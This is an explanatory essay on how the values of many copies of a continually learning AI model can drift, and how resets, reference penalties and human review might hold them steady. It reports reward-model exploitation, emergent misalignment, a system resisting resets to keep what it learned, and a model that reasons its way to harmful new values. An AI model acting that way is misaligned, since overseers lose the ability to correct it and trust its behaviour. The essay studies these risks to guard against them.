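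Copies can also affect one another's output without any training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had language models pass texts down a chain. The first model received a human-written text, and each later one received the previous model's version. They ran 50-step chains with each of six models, starting from 20 texts. The instructions were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

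To measure convergence, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from its value in the first:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the property towards *I*/(1 − *s*), wherever it started, and does so faster when *s* is closer to zero. For example, if *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, a property that starts at 1 falls to 0.6 after one chain and 0.52 after two, and approaches 0.5.

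Every combination of model, task and property had such a point. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, and was pulled towards its point more strongly than length, difficulty or positive tone. Texts converged most strongly when models continued them and least when models rephrased them, so models moved further towards their typical forms when the task left them more freedom. These forms also differed between models, with GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and GPT-4o-mini making them longer.

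Results from a single step could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. Copies that hand work to one another could similarly soften a blunt report of a mistake a little at each step, until the last reader didn't recognize the mistake as serious.

The models' weights stayed fixed, so these chains show how a model's existing biases shape a text over many steps. A similar pattern appears when learners' biases determine what a lineage ends up believing, but in that case the learners themselves change. The low toxicity is encouraging because it suggests that restraint learned in training can keep correcting the text, though that correction would weaken if later training changed the weights that produce it.

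A developer can tell the two kinds of change apart by giving the model the original task again without the accumulated text. If the model then behaves normally, clearing the text is enough. If the change remains, it is in the weights, and the developer has to retrain the model or restore an earlier version. The test should use several system prompts, since the student models in Vo and colleagues' study showed no sign of their preference when the system prompt was empty. The developer also has to run the test before anyone adds the accumulated text to the training data, because training on it could make a temporary change permanent.

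## Does keeping values stable also preserve mistakes?

If learning has changed a fleet's values, the developer can reset the copies to a saved version. The developer can also try to prevent such changes by keeping the fleet close to a reference copy, either by penalising distance from it during training or by averaging the trained model's weights with it. These methods preserve good and bad values equally, including any mistakes in the reference copy.

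### Resetting copies to a saved version

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the most thorough use of resets, applied to emulations, which are software models of individual human brains that could do people's jobs. An employer would save an emulation in a productive and loyal state, test it exhaustively, and run any number of copies from the file. After each copy had worked briefly, the employer would delete it before experience could change its values, then start a fresh one.

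Shulman argues that some emulations would accept being deleted, either because they see a near-identical copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a shared cause than about their own survival. He calls a group of such copies a superorganism. Its members could work more cheaply than emulations that insist on surviving, so he expects competition to favour them. Today's developers can restore a model's file without its agreement, but a future system that wanted to keep what it had learned would have a reason to resist.

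A reset also erases every new skill. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson objects that relying on one saved version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they learn, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A partial answer in Shulman's paper is to train many copies in different ways and build the next template from the best performers. But training may have changed the new template's values, so the employer would have to test it again.

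A developer can avoid some of this loss by keeping the lessons outside the weights. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated a training cycle four times. In each cycle they collected judgements about which of two answers was better, trained a reward model to predict those judgements, and trained a small language model to score well on the reward model. A larger model stood in for the human judges. In such training, the language model can exploit the reward model's errors, so that its score rises while its answers get worse.

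The most reliable method was to restart the language model from its original weights in every cycle while the reward model learned from all the judgements so far. Models that continued from their latest weights were exploiting the reward model's errors again by the second cycle and never recovered. Averaging the latest weights with the original ones brought steady improvement, but it remained less effective than a full restart and couldn't repair the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a model can gain from further training.

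A fleet's developer could likewise reset the weights and retrain on examples saved from the copies' work. But training on text that a changed copy wrote can pass that copy's values to the restored model, so saving human judgements is safer than saving the copies' own answers.

### What a pull towards the reference costs

A gentler method lets the fleet keep learning but takes back part of its movement in every generation. Let *x* be the distance a value has moved from the reference copy, *b* the steady bias from learning, and *k* the fraction of the distance that the pull removes:

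$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b - kx_t$$

The value stops moving when the pull cancels the bias, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{b}{k}$$

Without the pull, the value would move by *b* in every generation without limit.

Learning a skill also requires the weights to move, and the pull resists that movement too. Suppose learning closes a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to a skill's best level in each generation. With the pull, the fleet gets only *a*/(*a* + *k*) of the way to that level. The table sets *a* at 0.1 and uses a bias of 0.01 points per generation, as in the earlier model of bias and noise.

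| Strength of the pull (*k*) | Where the value settles | Share of the skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never (10 points after 1,000 generations) | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10 points away | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1 point away | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 points away | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 points away | 17% |

A pull of 0.01 looks like a good compromise. It also limits random movement. With 100 copies, noise typically moved the fleet 3.2 points in 1,000 generations without the pull, but with it the fleet would typically stay within about 0.7 points. The compromise depends on the bias being weak. If the copies' work pushed a value as hard as it pushes a skill, the pull could not keep the value stable while still letting the skill change.

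In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply the pull through the reward. The model is trained to maximise

$$\text{reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added the same kind of penalty while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on example answers. Some gave subtly bad advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Others were for harmless tasks, including questions in Faroese and algebra in which symbols such as "+" and "×" had swapped meanings.

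| Training data and measure | No defence | Penalty | Safe examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice: misaligned general answers | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Bad medical advice: misaligned general answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Faroese questions: correct answers | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |
| Algebra with swapped symbols, hardest level: correct answers | 37.7% | 0.0% | 38.5% |

The penalty prevented over 90% of the misalignment and did not stop the model from learning Faroese. But the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, where the right answers contradicted what it had already learned. Correcting a mistake in a reference copy also requires learning something that contradicts earlier training. Each figure comes from one run, and Kaczér and colleagues leave open how many real tasks the penalty would block.

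The last column shows a less demanding defence. The researchers added 5% more training examples, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. These examples preserve particular conduct and let the rest of the model change. But after the legal training, 15% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 2% under the penalty and 23% with no defence.

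Averaging back towards a reference works much like the pull. If the developer keeps a share η of the trained model and takes the rest from a fixed reference, the accumulated effect of a steady bias *b* settles at η*b*/(1 − η), or 9*b* when η is 0.9. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned original reduces the loss of safety and preserves performance on the new task.

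The same repair strength may not suit every copy, though. *TRACE* (2026) tested RESTA, a method that repairs safety by merging, on two models, one fine-tuned by a malicious customer and the other by a harmless one. The strength that raised the first model's safety from 10.5% to 74.4% cut the second model's accuracy at its task from 50.4% to 6.3%. This is a reason to repair only some layers, as Djuhera and colleagues do, or to set the strength separately for each copy.

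### Why developers move the reference

Developers who want a more skilled model often let the reference move. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 7B with the penalty above and compared fixed and moving references. With a fixed reference and a β of 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. With a β of 0.01, it reached −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but largely because the model was exploiting errors in the reward model.

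They solved this by measuring distance from a moving average of the model's own recent weights. They trained two models this way, merged them, and averaged the result back towards that cycle's starting weights, keeping 30% of the change. The next cycle started from there. How well the model pleased people, measured by side-by-side comparisons with other models, improved for three cycles and then levelled off.

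Because both references move, *WARP* does not hold values in place. Averaging back reduces a steady bias to 0.3*b* per cycle, but the next cycle starts from the new position and adds another 0.3*b*. The moving average has a similar effect. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive equations for the lag between a model and its moving average. If the average closes a fraction *m* of the gap at each step, those equations imply that the model and its reference end up moving together at a speed of

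$$v = \frac{m}{m + k}\,b$$

When *m* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.09, the value moves at a tenth of its original speed but never stops, as in the earlier example of merging with an ancestor.

Moving references have become popular because they can improve a model's skills considerably. Zhang and Ba used one to raise a small model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and another model's score on questions that require web-style searches from 29.7% to 45.8%, although they also changed how they calculated the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, because it found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate training and shrink the updates. Simply weakening the penalty over time helps less, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human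 Feedback* (2026).

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why training with a fixed reference model can fail however strongly it penalises departures from that model. A strong penalty keeps the model too close to the reference to reach the best answers. A weak one lets training favour answers that are merely good, and the best answers can become so rare that the model almost never produces one to learn from. In their constructed example, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to find a best answer, yet training can take exponentially many steps. If the reference is repeatedly updated to the latest model, training can use a strong penalty and still make progress. Huang and colleagues call this a "reference reset", although it does not restore the original reference.

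A developer who wants both skill and stable values could update the reference for skills during training and use a fixed set of examples or tests for values. If a training report mentions a penalty for moving away from a reference, readers can infer little about long-term values unless they also know whether the reference itself is updated.

### When the reference copy is wrong

Suppose the original model is five points less honest than its developer intended, and feedback from users would raise its honesty by 0.05 points per generation. Without a pull toward the original, the fleet would reach the intended level in 100 generations. With a pull of 0.05, it would settle one point above the original, leaving four-fifths of the flaw in place. The pull resists this improvement as strongly as it would resist a decline of the same size.

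Averaging a model with a reference model also brings back the reference model's weaknesses. This happened when Hu and colleagues mixed tuned models with the less safe base models they were tuned from. They argue that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, and found that mixing barely changed scores on a test of hazardous knowledge.

Better references also give better results for skills. *ARMOR* (2026) restarted training from a model at its peak and from a later version whose performance had dropped. Both runs improved, but the one that started from the better reference reached markedly higher performance.

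A developer that knew about a flaw could correct the reference and redeploy, but finding the flaw is harder. Ten thousand copies of one model that give the same wrong answer provide no more evidence than one copy does, and they may all fail at once. A separately trained lineage could expose the flaw by disagreeing. If 10% of lineages had a given flaw and flaws arose independently, a second lineage would lack the first one's flaw 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between lineages, that figure would fall to 18%.

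Models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this similarity arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) find that better models make more similar mistakes, which weakens the case for using one model to check another. None of these studies measured shared flaws in values.

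Lineages that differ enough to reveal each other's mistakes may also become too different to merge, as Gilestro's did after several generations of learning. A developer could keep a second lineage solely for testing and never merge it with the fleet. People could then investigate where the two disagree, although the disagreement alone wouldn't show which lineage was right.

### Fixed, correctable or free

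The case for fixing an AI system's values is that developers can test a saved model thoroughly, while later learning can change it in ways nobody has examined. Fixed values also protect the system against pressure from users and competitors, and against its own clever arguments. Shulman points out that copies regularly reset to a saved state could staff an army, a police force or a team of treaty inspectors without ideological drift, and that they could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

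If all values are fixed, somebody has to choose them early, when people have the least experience of how they work out. This objection has less force against a few narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, than against a complete moral outlook. Brennan and colleagues likewise argued for a fixed prohibition where a single violation could end the whole fleet.

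A second position is that pressure from users should not change a model's values, but people should still be able to correct them deliberately. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that the target of alignment changes because regulations and cultural norms change and developers discover new kinds of failure. It proposes training on current preferences with a penalty for departing from earlier aligned models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, says that the company wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with part of it after genuine reflection.

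Whether correction improves a fleet's values depends on the people who control it. A company could use the same access to make a fleet more profitable and less honest, and a government could use it to make the fleet more obedient. Well-meaning people could also approve a long series of small changes that they would have rejected as a single step. Supporters of correction can reply that fixed values have the same weakness, since somebody with the same motives might have chosen them. They can also argue that a mistake is less bad if people can still correct it.

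Hanson rejects the assumption that people should control these values at all. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* begins with human culture. People can easily try new songs or tools one by one, but one person can't easily follow different norms from everyone around them. Norms therefore improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink or disappear. Hanson thinks modern cultures change faster than they did centuries ago, while there are fewer distinct cultures and less selection among them. He therefore thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that norms are drifting away from what helps a society last. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually almost stop innovation.

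Digital minds could replace the missing people, but if they learned their values from human culture, they might inherit its drift. Hanson expects selection among them to be much stronger, because copies would multiply until wages fell to subsistence and failing cultures died out. He is less sure how varied their cultures would be. Cheap communication would push them towards one culture, but groups might handle the transition to a digital society differently. Strict human control would stop them from forming separate cultures with their own norms, which Hanson considers a neglected downside of AI safety. He would let their values change in roughly the same ways, and by roughly the same amount, as human values would have changed anyway.

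The main problem with this argument is that selection favours values that help their holders spread, whether or not those values are good. In a scenario Shulman describes, harsh competition might force emulations to accept alterations that made them more productive but risked insanity or changed values. They could end up as a population that earlier generations would consider worthless. Hanson accepts that digital minds might go through the same amount of cultural change much faster than people. People would then have less time to notice a mistake and respond.

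Hanson's point about variety still holds despite these objections. If a fleet is tied to one reference copy, its developer has no alternative values to compare and may never learn that another set would have worked better. The developer could run several lineages with different, openly stated values and let people judge the results. This would provide variety without leaving the choice of values to competition, but it would not satisfy Hanson, who wants digital minds to develop their own cultures.

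### Who decides that a change is an improvement?

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing each retrained model against a frozen record of earlier behaviour and keeping the old version in case the developer needs to restore it. Such a test would flag a model that had become more careful with patients' records as readily as one that had become careless, so somebody still has to decide whether to keep each change.

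A model's own reasons cannot establish whether a change in its values is an improvement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives two examples of where moral reflection might lead. One model might extend its concern to animals, which many people would welcome, while another might conclude that it should end all suffering by mass murder. Both could present their new view as a simpler and more consistent version of the old one.

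At present, the developer decides whether to keep a change. Hospitals and patients should have a say in changes that affect patients, because they know the consequences better and do not profit from the model's sales. The developer could show them unlabeled pairs of answers from the old and new versions, including answers to cases that the copies never met at work. Reviewers should then learn where the change came from. A change that raised the scores of the copies that first adopted it would have tended to spread whether or not it was good, so it needs stronger independent support. The developer could also give a separate lineage the same facts and arguments without the same rewards. If it reached the same conclusion, this would be some evidence for the change, though the two lineages might share a blind spot.

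*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that models with the same alignment score can respond at different speeds to later training. Even a careful review of answers can miss this difference, so the developer should also train a spare copy of each version on a small amount of bad data and compare how quickly the copies' behavior deteriorates.

If reviewers approve a change, the new model can become the reference copy, but the developer should keep the original too. Suppose reviewers allow a model to differ from its reference by up to one point on an honesty test. After 50 approvals, the fleet could be 50 points from where it began without failing a review. A separate limit on the total distance from the original would force people to decide openly whether to go further.
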